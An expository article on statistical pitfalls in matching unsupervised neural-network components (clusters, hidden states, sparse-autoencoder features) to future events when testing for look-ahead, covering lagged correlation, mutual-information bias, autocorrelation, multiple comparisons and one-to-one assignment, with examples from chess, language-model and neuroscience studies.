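# Matching Unsupervised Components to Future Observations, and the Selection Bias It Creates

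## Components without labels, future events and the problem of matching them

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Researchers can record those numbers while the network plays a game or writes a sentence. The result is a very large table with a row for each moment and a column for each unit. Unsupervised methods break this table into recurring parts, or components. They are called unsupervised because they use only the recorded activity, without any description of what was on the board or page at the time. The components therefore have no labels, and someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one stands for.

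Researchers often want to know whether a component looks ahead, meaning that its present activity contains information about a future event beyond what present and past observations already supply. For example, the activity of a chess network might contain the move it will play three turns from now, which would be some evidence that it plans. To test for look-ahead, a researcher compares the unlabelled components with what happened later, usually many components with many events at many delays, and keeps the best fit. This procedure, called matching, takes little effort but is easy to get wrong, because such a wide search finds good fits even in pure noise.

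### Clusters, hidden states and dictionary features

A network's activity at one moment is a list of numbers, one per unit, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together, and each group is a component. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the activity of a language model that had to fetch a key and get through a locked door in a small text-drawn maze, reasoning in writing before every step. They averaged the activity of one layer over each sentence of the reasoning, which gave 2,880 numbers per sentence, and compressed these to 100. Then they ran k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. They chose 12 centres, which gave 12 components.

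A hidden Markov model also represents change over time. It assumes that the system is always in one of a fixed number of unobserved states, that each state makes certain patterns of activity likely, and that the next state depends only on the present one. Fitting the model means estimating the patterns and the transition probabilities together. In *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns*, Maboudi, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while rats ran along a track for water. They fitted a 30-state model to short bursts of activity that occurred when the animals were not running, without giving it the rat's position. They then matched states to positions by applying the model to activity from the running periods and noting where the rat was when each state was likely. The states formed a rough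 map of the track. In one session, the researchers could estimate the rat's position from the states with a median error of 5 cm, compared with 47 cm when they shuffled the positions first. Because the states were matched to the rat's present position, the result is not evidence for or against look-ahead, but a search for look-ahead uses the same method with a later event in place of the present position.

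Dictionary features are the third kind. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the methods that produce them were the most popular unsupervised methods in the field. The researcher trains a small two-layer network to rebuild the recorded activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than the activity has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, and a transcoder rebuilds what a layer of the original network computes from that input. Each direction is one feature, also called a latent, and most features are inactive on any given input. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess network. Feature 1214 in layer 14 is active on the square where the network's preferred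 move would put a piece. When they checked this with a hand-written rule, 99.2% of the feature's activations fell on such a square (its precision), and it was active on 78.7% of such squares (its recall).

A network's own parts can also serve as components. For example, researchers have matched single channels in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A channel is one of the stacked grids of numbers that make up a layer.

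### Why the components have no meaning of their own

K-means is fitted to produce compact groups, a hidden Markov model to make the recorded activity probable, and a sparse autoencoder to give a good reconstruction from few features. None of these objectives involves the meaning of the components. The numbering is also arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 9 in the next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a test in which clusters of a language model's activity should correspond to languages, and the researchers had to pair each cluster with its closest language before they could grade the results.

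The groups may not match any category a person would think of, which is a more serious problem than the numbering. Okcu and colleagues had independent labels for what each sentence of reasoning was doing, such as reading the maze or working out a move, and they measured how closely the 12 clusters agreed with these labels. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings. They were right to keep the numbers as names. They then compared the clusters with the moment at which the model settled on its move, and found that cluster 10 accounted for 14.0% of the sentences where this happened and 5.9% of control sentences at similar positions in the reasoning.

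With a supervised probe, the researcher instead starts with a concept, labels a set of examples ("a box moves within ten steps" or "no box moves"), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the network's activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes looking for the roles of given components from looking for components that fill given roles, as probing does. A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. Probes also have statistical problems of their own, and a good probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. But the researcher decides what a probe will predict before seeing any results, whereas an unlabelled component is given its meaning afterwards.

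### Discovering, matching, scoring

The researcher first discovers the components from activity alone, then compares them with events and picks the pairs that seem to belong together. Finally, the researcher scores how well the component and event in each pair agree, and judges whether luck could have produced that score. These three stages, discovery, matching and scoring, correspond roughly to decomposition, description and validation, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists as the steps of reverse engineering a network. A match is only a hypothesis, and the review criticizes people in the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

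In practice, researchers tend to merge the last two stages, and most of the statistical problems start there. Picking the best pair requires scores, so the researcher fills a table with them, picks the highest, and then reports that same score as the evidence.

Researchers choose the layer, the kind of component and the number of components during discovery, and they do so in several ways. Okcu and colleagues tried another clustering method, which discarded 77.1% of the sentences as noise, and preferred k-means because it gave every sentence a cluster. Maboudi and colleagues report that they chose 30 states arbitrarily and that the states stayed informative about position over a wide range of other numbers. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model to the weights of an artificial network as they change over time. It chose the number of states using both the model's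 predictions on data left out of the fit and a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Such choices don't bias the later match as long as the researcher makes them without using the events. If the researcher finds no good match with 12 clusters and then tries 20, the number of clusters becomes part of the search.

The choices at the matching stage are easier to lose track of. The researcher decides which events to list, which delays to try, which score to compute, whether a drop in activity counts as well as a rise, and what rule turns the table of scores into pairs (the assignment). The search family consists of all the combinations that could have become the reported match, including those nobody wrote down. At the scoring stage, the researcher chooses which data the final number comes from and what to compare it with. Both choices matter a great deal, and many papers describe them only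 briefly.

### Two early attempts in chess

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mostly used supervised probes to find out which human chess concepts AlphaZero's network had picked up. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. The researchers worried that probes would miss anything not on their list of concepts, so they also broke up the network's activity without labels. After each of the network's 20 blocks, there are 256 non-negative numbers for every square of the board. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates these numbers as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, called factors, with no negative weights. In symbols, Z ≈ ΩF, where Z is the activity, F the factors and Ω the weight of each factor on each square. The researchers chose F and Ω to minimise the squared error over 10,000 positions. They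 used 36 factors per block, which gave 720 block-factor pairs.

McGrath and colleagues did the matching by eye, drawing each factor's weights over the board for 50 random positions and looking for a pattern. A factor in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the side to play, which was about as close as they came to finding look-ahead. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. They suggested that the number of factors may have been wrong, that activity at a square may not always concern that square, or that some factors are too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. They also wrote that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input and watching the result. That caution was warranted because, with 720 pictures to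 look through, a few would probably resemble something in chess whatever the network was doing, and matching by eye produces no scores from which to work out how many.

Three years later, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studied plans directly. It builds on *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which searched AlphaZero for "dynamic" concepts, those that motivate a sequence of moves, and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them. Poupart used Leela Chess Zero and generated a good continuation and a worse one from each starting position. Each training example joined the network's activity on the starting board to its activity on a later board from one of the two continuations.

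The dictionary had two parts, common features c and differentiating features d. Alongside the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, the training penalty included

|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ ⊙ d⁻|,

summed over features, where plus and minus stand for the two continuations and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The first term pushes the common features to take the same values on both lines. The second is large when a differentiating feature is active on both, so it pushes each of them to pick a side. If all goes well, whatever depends on the starting position ends up in c and whatever belongs to the plan ends up in d.

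The dictionary had 2,048 features for activity of 256 dimensions, with about 73 active at a time. Poupart interpreted each feature from the 16 samples that activated it most, and describes the examples in the paper as "cherry-picked". One feature seems to concern the protection of pieces, and another threats by a rook. Poupart also trained a probe to tell the better line from the worse one. In the paper's table, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 on the differentiating features and 0.537 on the common ones, but in the paper's text the common features score higher. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two classes are equally frequent, so the separation is slight in either case. Some features responded only to one square or one particular line of play.

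These features are also harder to interpret as look-ahead because half of each training example is activity recorded when the later board is the network's input. A feature for a rook threat may therefore just be detecting a threat that is already on that board.

### A search with nothing to find

The running example is an invented data set, and it is useful because the right answer is known. It has 2,000 time steps, 200 components and 8 events. Each component and each event is a series of numbers, one per step. For an event, think of the distance between a box and its goal; a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no event where a score needs one. Every series follows the same recipe,

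x(t) = 0.95 · x(t−1) + fresh random noise,

and every series has its own noise. No component has anything to do with any event unless someone adds a relation on purpose.

The lag h is the number of steps from the component's activity at time t to the event at time t + h. The example uses lags from 1 to 50, so the event always comes later. The horizon is the largest lag at which a component is said to carry information about the event. Reporting a match at lag 40 therefore means claiming a horizon of at least 40 steps, and every such claim is false in these data.

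The 0.95 produces autocorrelation, which the US National Weather Service defines as the correlation of a variable with itself lagged in time. The autocorrelation at a distance of k steps is 0.95 to the power k, which gives 0.95 after one step, 0.60 after ten, 0.36 after twenty and 0.08 after fifty. Recorded activity is often autocorrelated too, because a board or a text changes a little at a time. Neighbouring steps largely repeat each other, so 2,000 of them contain far less evidence than 2,000 independent observations would. A component that only tracks the present will also correlate with the future. If a component copied an event's current value exactly, it would correlate at 0.60 with the value ten steps later without any look-ahead.

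The null hypothesis, which the researcher has to rule out, is that the component and the event are unrelated and agree only by luck. A permutation test estimates how much agreement luck produces. The researcher rearranges one of the two series to break the link between them, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If 20 out of 1,000 rearrangements score at least as high as the real data, a score that high has a probability of roughly 0.02 under the null hypothesis. The rat study shuffled positions for this purpose. The choice of what to rearrange matters because scrambling individual time steps also destroys the autocorrelation, which makes the comparison unfair.

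With 200 components, 8 events and 50 lags, the table of scores has 80,000 entries. If a researcher reports the match with the highest score, that match will tend to score lower on fresh data. The part of the drop caused by choosing the match for its high score is the selection bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, covers this under circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In the running example, the bias is the entire score, because the best of the 80,000 correlations is usually near 0.4, while any pair averages zero on fresh data.

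## Scoring a component against a future event at many lags

To check for look-ahead in the running example, a researcher compares 200 components with 8 events at 50 lags, usually scoring each comparison with the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For a lag of h steps, the researcher shifts the event series back by h steps, so that each component value is paired with the event's value h steps later, and correlates the two series.

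### The lagged correlation

For a component x and an event y recorded over n steps, the correlation at lag h is

r(h) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(y(t+h) − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x(t) − x̄)² · Σ (y(t+h) − ȳ)² ].

Each sum runs from t = 1 to t = n − h, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the x and y values it includes. Because the lag is on y, a positive h means that the event comes after the component. Kushnarev's lecture notes, *Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation*, also put the lag on the second series, but some software does not. In R, ccf(x, y) puts the lag on x, so a component that leads the event peaks at a negative lag. A researcher who overlooks this can mistake a component that follows an event for one that predicts it.

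A tiny case shows the procedure. Suppose a recording lasts eight steps, the component is active (1, otherwise 0) at steps 2 and 5, and the event happens at steps 4 and 7. At each lag, the researcher shifts the event series, drops the steps that no longer have a partner, and computes the correlation of what remains:

| Lag | Pairs left | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 7 | −0.40 |
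| 2 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.67 |

These numbers form the score-by-lag curve when plotted against the lag, and the curve peaks at lag 2. The component and the event never coincide at the other three lags, but the correlation at lag 3 is twice as strong as at lag 0 because fewer pairs remain.

The running example is one unbroken recording, so it loses only 50 of its 2,000 steps at lag 50. Games and texts come in episodes, and the loss is much greater because it makes no sense to pair the last move of one game with the opening of the next. If the 2,000 steps came from 40 games of 50 moves, each game would supply 50 − h pairs at lag h, leaving 1,600 pairs in total at lag 10, 400 at lag 40 and none at lag 50. The remaining pairs also come from particular parts of the game. At lag 40, the component's activity comes from the first 10 moves and the events from the last 10, so a change in the curve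 between lag 10 and lag 40 may only reflect the difference between openings and endings. If the games vary in length, only the long ones have pairs at long lags, and in a puzzle those may be the hard levels or the ones the network failed to solve.

A partial remedy is to use, at every lag, only the starting steps that still have a partner at the longest lag. With a longest lag of 25, the 40 games would supply 1,000 pairs at each lag. The component's values are then the same at every lag, but the events still come from later in the game as the lag increases.

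### Yes-or-no events and discrete codes

Correlation suits two graded series, but many events are yes-or-no, such as whether a box moves at a given step. For these, the AUC (area under the curve) is often easier to interpret. It is the probability that the component is more active at a randomly chosen moment h steps before an event than at a randomly chosen moment with no event h steps later. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the component tends to be less active before the event. But accepting both directions doubles the number of possible matches.

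The AUC doesn't depend on how common the event is, so it is easy to compare across events, but it can make a component look better than it is when the event is rare. Suppose an event occurs on 1% of 10,000 steps, and a component passes its threshold before 80% of the events and on 10% of the other steps. If its activity is roughly bell-shaped in both groups, its AUC is about 0.93. Yet the component gives 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so its precision is only 7.5%.

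F1 does count the false alarms. It combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.14 here. For the chess feature that Lin and colleagues checked with a hand-written rule, it gives 0.88. F1 suits components that are themselves on or off, such as clusters and sparse features, but it needs a threshold, and its baseline moves with the event. A component that is always on scores 0.18 for an event that happens on 10% of steps and 0.67 for one that happens on half of them. An F1 of 0.6 therefore means nothing until one knows how common the event is. (For language models, researchers can also score a feature by the tokens it promotes, which a later section covers.)

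Neither score works when the component is a code with many values, such as "cluster 7 of 12". Nor does correlation, since the numbering is arbitrary. Mutual information avoids the problem because it uses only how often each code and each event value occur together:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. It is 0 when the two are independent, and 2 when the code always determines which of four equally likely moves will follow. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, including kinds that correlation misses, but calculating it requires estimating many more probabilities.

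### Measuring a language model's horizon with codes

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to study how far ahead a language model plans before it produces its next token. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, gave them the start of a sequence (the prefix) and let them continue. Their component was a summary of the model's computation on the prefix in all layers but the last. They scored it against the model's own final-layer state at each later token, which determines that token's probabilities, rather than against an external event.

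Both objects are too large to count directly. In one of the tasks, the prefix computation has 591,360 numbers on average. The researchers compressed them with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short vector, replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and tries to rebuild the input from that entry. The entry's number is the code. They used 256 codes for the prefix and 64 for the later states, and trained the two compressors separately, giving neither any information about the other's input. Then they counted how often each prefix code occurred with each later code, computed the mutual information at each distance, and divided each value by the largest one on the curve.

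The shape of the curve depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where the tokens allowed next depend mostly on local rules, the information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with over 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline. In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the edges of a small graph in random order, and the model must write a route from node 1 to node 2. The information stayed high along the route, and on the shorter routes the prefix code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

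That last result may have a less interesting explanation. In the shorter task, each graph has two correct routes and no extra branches attached to the goal, so the goal has exactly two neighbours, and the second intermediate node is always one of them. A prefix code that only reflected which nodes appear beside node 2 in the prompt would share a lot of information with the later state, even if the model had not yet worked out a path.

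The same applies to their test for alternatives. On the shorter routes, the prefix code of a model trained in the standard way had 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model did not take as about a decoy route. On the longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. But the decoys never reach the goal, so information about the goal's neighbours would also raise this ratio. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

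They also don't interpret its absolute size, for three reasons. Information between codes can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes (6 bits for 64 codes), so it depends on a setting the experimenter picked. Compression discards information, so the result is a poor guide to the total in the original states. And their questions only require comparisons within one experiment. The second reason matters a lot here because the relative error in rebuilding the prefix computation was 0.47 for the grammar and 0.75 for the shorter paths, so the two tasks' codes are not equally good summaries. In a check with pairs of variables whose true mutual information they knew, the codes ranked the cases correctly at every codebook size they tried. That supports comparing points on one curve. But because each curve is divided by its largest value, every curve peaks at 1, however little information there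 is at the peak.

### Why counted information is too high

Mutual information computed from counts is biased upward. If two unrelated coins are tossed together 100 times, the estimate is zero only if the counts factorise exactly, for instance with 25 tosses in each of the four combinations. Real counts will be something like 28, 23, 22 and 27, and any such departure makes the estimate positive. Since the estimate can never be negative, these errors can't cancel out. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) note in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* that chance differences between a neuron's responses to two stimuli make the neuron seem more informative than it is, and that averaging over many neurons doesn't remove the bias.

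The size of the bias follows from a simple argument, which Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, sets out in full. Entropy measures how spread out a variable is. Estimated from n independent observations of a variable with r possible values, it comes out too low by about (r − 1)/2n, in natural-log units. Mutual information is the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus the entropy of the pair. If X has r values and Y has s, the pair has rs, so the biases combine to

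−(r − 1)/2n − (s − 1)/2n + (rs − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. The bias falls as data accumulate and grows roughly with the product of the two numbers of codes, so a finer clustering appears more informative merely because it has more codes. In *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations in the mouse auditory midbrain*, the estimated information rose with the number of response clusters even for artificial random responses, whose true information was zero. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on sample size and number of bins in simulated neurons.

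For 256 prefix codes and 64 later codes, the formula gives a bias of about 0.012 bits with a million pairs and 0.12 bits with 100,000. Ince and colleagues found in a simulation with 256 possible responses that the bias became negligible once each stimulus had about 32 trials per possible response. The same ratio would require about 524,000 pairs for these codes.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report in an appendix that their samples were very large compared with the number of codes, and that the simple count, a first-order correction and a more elaborate estimator all gave essentially identical values. However, they give the bias a minus sign and add the correction when they should subtract it. Bâ and Ince et al. both give a positive bias. The printed correction would double the error, but with samples this large the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

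With less data, the bias would distort a relative curve too. Suppose the true information falls from 1 bit at the first token to zero at the thirtieth, and the bias is 0.12 bits throughout. After division by the peak, the curve levels off at about 0.11, which could be mistaken for weak long-range planning. Losing samples at the ends of episodes makes this worse, because the bias then grows with the lag. With 12 clusters, four possible moves and the 40 games described above, the bias is about 0.015 bits at lag 10, where 1,600 pairs remain, and 0.06 bits at lag 40, where 400 remain. The curve would rise fourfold even if the clusters and moves were unrelated. Autocorrelation, which the formula ignores, would increase the bias further.

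Subtracting the estimated bias works only while the bias is small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) groups its estimates by occupancy, a ratio that approaches 1 as repeated values disappear from the sample. At occupancies below 0.05, the standard correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Above 0.3, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed the corrected values below zero, though the true quantity cannot be negative. Ince and colleagues say the uncorrected number may be better for testing only whether a relation exists, because corrections add noise. The test must be one that the bias does not affect, such as a permutation test, where the rearranged data have the same number of codes and samples.

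### How many observations 2,000 steps are worth

Correlations between unrelated pairs scatter evenly around zero, so they don't have this upward bias. With n independent observations, their standard deviation is about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for n = 2,000. The usual 5% test flags correlations more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which here means above 0.044 or below -0.044.

The steps of the running example are not independent. A correlation is essentially an average of products, x(t) times y(t+h), and when both series change slowly, neighbouring products are nearly the same. For two unrelated series, the correlation between one product and the product k steps later is ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k), where ρₓ(k) and ρᵧ(k) are the autocorrelations of the two series at distance k. Adding up these overlaps gives the variance of the correlation, which Kushnarev states as

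(1/n) [ 1 + 2 Σ ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k) ], with k running from 1 upwards.

If each series follows the recipe of the running example, with one-step autocorrelations a and b, then ρₓ(k) = aᵏ and ρᵧ(k) = bᵏ. The sum is a geometric series, and the bracket becomes 1 + 2ab/(1 − ab), or (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). The data are therefore worth

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent observations. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, call this the effective sample size. The formula goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935, according to Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*.

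With a = b = 0.95, the product ab is 0.9025, and 2,000 steps are worth about 102. The true standard deviation is 0.099, more than four times the naive figure. A correlation needs to reach about 0.19 before it is unusual for a single pair, and about two thirds of unrelated pairs exceed the naive limit of 0.044. The problem is noticeable even in series that are much less sluggish:

| One-step autocorrelation of both series | What 2,000 steps are worth | Unrelated pairs that pass the naive 5% test |
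|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 439 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 210 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 102 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 84% |

The formula contains the product of a and b, so the inflation disappears if either series has no autocorrelation. The same correlation can also be strong evidence for one component and none for another. For an event with an autocorrelation of 0.95, the correlation with an unrelated component has a standard deviation of 0.037 if the component's autocorrelation is 0.5, and 0.128 if it is 0.99. Ranking components by raw correlation therefore tends to put the slowest ones first, whether or not they are related to the event.

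Afyouni and colleagues showed the effect in brain scans by correlating activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. Since the two people were scanned separately and at rest, about 6 regions should have passed a 5% test by chance. The naive test flagged 40. After a correction that used each pair's own autocorrelation, 3 remained. The correction was large for a region with strong autocorrelation and had almost no effect on one with very little, which is a good reason not to apply one average correction to a table of scores.

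The short formula holds only for series whose autocorrelation decays geometrically. For other stationary series (those whose average, spread and autocorrelation stay constant over time), the longer sum works, but the researcher has to estimate every term from the data. These estimates are mostly noise at long lags, and as Medrano and colleagues point out, the noise accumulates in the sum. People usually cut the sum off, for instance at a fifth of the length of the recording. A series that drifts steadily in one direction may have no stable autocorrelation to estimate.

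### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, used recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice watching visual stimuli. Meijer correlated each neuron's spike count per minute with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of the recording. At the 5% level, 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with Bitcoin and 68.8% with Ethereum. When random numbers replaced the price, 4.9% did, about the rate expected by chance. Minute-long bins are unusual in neuroscience, so Meijer also tried 500 windows of 300 milliseconds spread across each session, and about 60% of neurons still correlated significantly.

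Running 40,010 tests is likely to produce some false positives. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs much stronger evidence to pass. After the correction, 34.7% of the neurons still correlated significantly with Bitcoin and 33.9% with Ethereum.

The Bonferroni correction failed because it corrects for running many tests but requires each test to use the correct chance distribution of correlations, which these did not. In the running example, with 80,000 scores, Bonferroni raises the naive limit from 1.96 to 4.98 standard deviations, or from 0.044 to 0.111. But the true standard deviation is 0.099, so about 26% of unrelated pairs exceed the corrected limit. This produces some 20,000 false matches, even though many people consider the correction too strict. With the right standard deviation,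 the limit would be 0.49 and false matches would be rare. Even then, the best of the 80,000 scores would need separate treatment because it was selected for being the highest.

Meijer traced most of the effect to slow trends. Filtering the slowest fluctuations out of the prices sharply reduced the share of significant neurons, while filtering out the faster ones raised it a little. A network's activity can also drift over a game. Boxes reach their goals one by one, the number of legal moves shrinks, and any component that rises or falls over the game will correlate with any event that does the same.

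### Prewhitening and its limits

Another approach, called prewhitening, is to remove the autocorrelation before computing the score. The researcher fits a model that predicts each value of one series from its past values, and keeps only the residuals. The researcher then applies the same fitted model to the other series and correlates the two filtered series at each lag. Dean and Dunsmuir (2016), in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series*, recommend prewhitening for studies of perception, movement and the brain, where they say researchers often rely on raw lagged correlations without justification.

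In the running example, the filter is x(t) − 0.95·x(t−1), which recovers exactly the noise added at each step. The 1,999 filtered values are independent, the standard deviation of the correlation returns to 0.022, and the naive test passes the intended 5% of unrelated pairs. Only one of the two series has to lose its autocorrelation, because the inflation depends on the product of the two autocorrelations. Filtering each series with its own model is also a valid way to check for any relation, but it distorts the shape of the curve when one exists.

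Prewhitening also changes the shape of the curve. In the raw data, neighbouring lags give almost the same score. For an unrelated pair in the running example, scores ten lags apart have a correlation of 0.91. A chance match therefore appears as a smooth hump many lags wide, which is what people expect a real effect to look like. After prewhitening, the hump breaks up into small scattered values, while a real dependence at one lag stands out as a spike.

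Afyouni and colleagues object that filtering needs accurate estimates of the autocorrelation, and that it changes the question, since the score now relates the unpredictable parts of the two series instead of the series the researcher observed. Each filtered value also mixes in earlier time points, so it no longer belongs to one moment, which is a problem when the claim is about timing. Filtering also weakens slow fluctuations and strengthens fast ones. A network that holds a plan for twenty moves would have a component that barely changes over that time, and the filter would keep little more than the moments when the plan begins and ends.

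Subtracting 0.95 times the previous value makes no sense for a sequence of cluster numbers. The same filter turns a yes-or-no event into a series with four values, which no longer suits AUC or F1. Dean and Dunsmuir note that autocorrelation also limits mutual information, so switching to that score doesn't solve the problem. For cluster numbers and yes-or-no events, a researcher can instead leave the series unfiltered and estimate the effect of chance from surrogates, which are altered copies of the data that keep the autocorrelation and break only the link between component and event.

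## Assigning components to events: best match, thresholds and one-to-one matching

At any one lag, the scores form a table with a row for each component and a column for each event. An assignment rule turns this table into a list of pairs. The choice of rule affects which pairs result and how well unrelated data would appear to match.

Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, gives a table small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its numbers describe 300 moments in a game. The rows show which of three clusters the network's activity was in, and the columns show which move the network made five steps later:

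| | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Cluster B | 21 | 40 | 39 |
| Cluster C | 39 | 39 | 22 |

### Four rules applied to one table

| Rule | Pairs | Moves guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best cluster for each move | A–left, B–right, B–up | not defined |
| Every cell above a threshold of 35 | A–left, B–right, B–up, C–left, C–right | not defined |
| Best move for each cluster (many-to-one) | A–left, B–right, C–left or C–right | 129 of 300 (43.0%) |
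| Best one-to-one assignment | A–left, B–up, C–right | 128 of 300 (42.7%) |

The first rule selects a component as the one that anticipates each event, even when no component is related to that event. It can also select the same component for several events, as it does with cluster B. The selections are not a set of predictions, because B would stand for two different moves at once.

A threshold can leave an event without a match, which is an advantage when most events have none. It can also produce a long list. In the running example, a correlation of 0.19 is unusual for a single unrelated pair, but at any one lag there are 1,600 pairs, and about 80 of them pass that threshold by chance. (A search through the channels of a Sokoban-playing network, described in a later section, uses a threshold on the AUC.)

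The many-to-one rule assigns each cluster the move that most often follows it, so several clusters can share a move. This suits fine-grained clusterings, where two clusters may be variants of the same thing. The one-to-one rule gives each cluster one move and each move one cluster, which suits the stronger claim that the components correspond to the events. Both accuracies are less impressive given that always guessing "left" would be correct 110 times (36.7%).

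### Finding the best one-to-one assignment

An obvious way to build one-to-one pairs is to take the largest number in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. This greedy method picks A–left (50) and B–right (40), which leaves only C–up (22), for a total of 112. Pairing B with up (39) instead loses one moment at the second step but leaves right free for C (39), raising the total to 128.

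The Hungarian algorithm finds the best total without trying every combination. It works with costs, so the first step is to subtract every number from the largest one, 50. The next steps subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and then do the same for each column:

| | Costs | After the row step | After the column step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0, 25, 25 | 0, 25, 25 | 0, 25, 24 |
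| Cluster B | 29, 10, 11 | 19, 0, 1 | 19, 0, 0 |
| Cluster C | 11, 11, 28 | 0, 0, 17 | 0, 0, 16 |

Every one-to-one assignment uses exactly one cell from each row, so subtracting 10 from every cell in row B lowers the cost of every assignment by 10 and doesn't change which one is best. The same holds for columns. No cost is now below zero, so no assignment can beat one that consists entirely of zeros. The last column of the table contains such an assignment: A–left, B–up, C–right. The subtractions add up to 10 + 11 + 1 = 22, which is the original cost of this assignment, and 3 × 50 − 22 gives the total of 128.

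Larger tables often have no complete set of zeros at this point. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered cell, adds it to every cell where two lines cross, and checks again for a complete set. This is equivalent to subtracting the number from every uncovered row and adding it to every covered column, so the best assignment stays the same.

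Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian algorithm for one-to-one matching in 1955 as a pencil-and-paper method, and later authors turned it into a computer program and extended it to tables that are not square (Oehlschlägel, 2007, *Truecluster matching*). Trying every one-to-one pairing of K clusters with K events takes K! attempts, while the algorithm's work grows as K³. For K = 12, K! is about 479 million and K³ is 1,728. In the running example, the algorithm matches 8 components to events and leaves the other 192 unmatched.

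One-to-one matching returns 8 pairs however weak they are, because it maximises the total score and sets no minimum for any single pair. A researcher can drop weak pairs afterwards, but that adds a threshold to the search. The scores must also be meaningful to add. Adding counts gives the number of correct guesses, but a sum of correlations has no such interpretation, and the algorithm treats one pair at 0.9 and another at 0.1 as equal to two pairs at 0.5.

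### How optimal matching raises the chance level

Suppose coin flips assign each of 10 moments to one of two clusters and one of two moves. If the researcher fixes the pairing in advance, say cluster A with left and cluster B with right, it will be correct for 5 moments on average. Optimal matching instead uses whichever pairing is correct more often, so if the fixed pairing is correct for 3 moments, it uses the other, which is correct for 7. Its accuracy is therefore above 50% unless each pairing is correct for exactly 5 moments, which happens about a quarter of the time.

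Bourel, Ghattas and González (2019), in *Comparing partitions through the Matching Error*, derived the exact average for this case. Stated as an accuracy, for an even number of points n, it is

½ + ½ · C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the points. This gives 62.3% for 10 points and 54.0% for 100. The excess over 50% is roughly 0.4/√n, so it shrinks slowly.

More clusters give more pairings to choose from. Bourel and colleagues generated two unrelated partitions of 1,000 points into 15 groups of about equal size, and the best matching aligned 11.9% of the points. A pairing fixed in advance would align about 6.7%.

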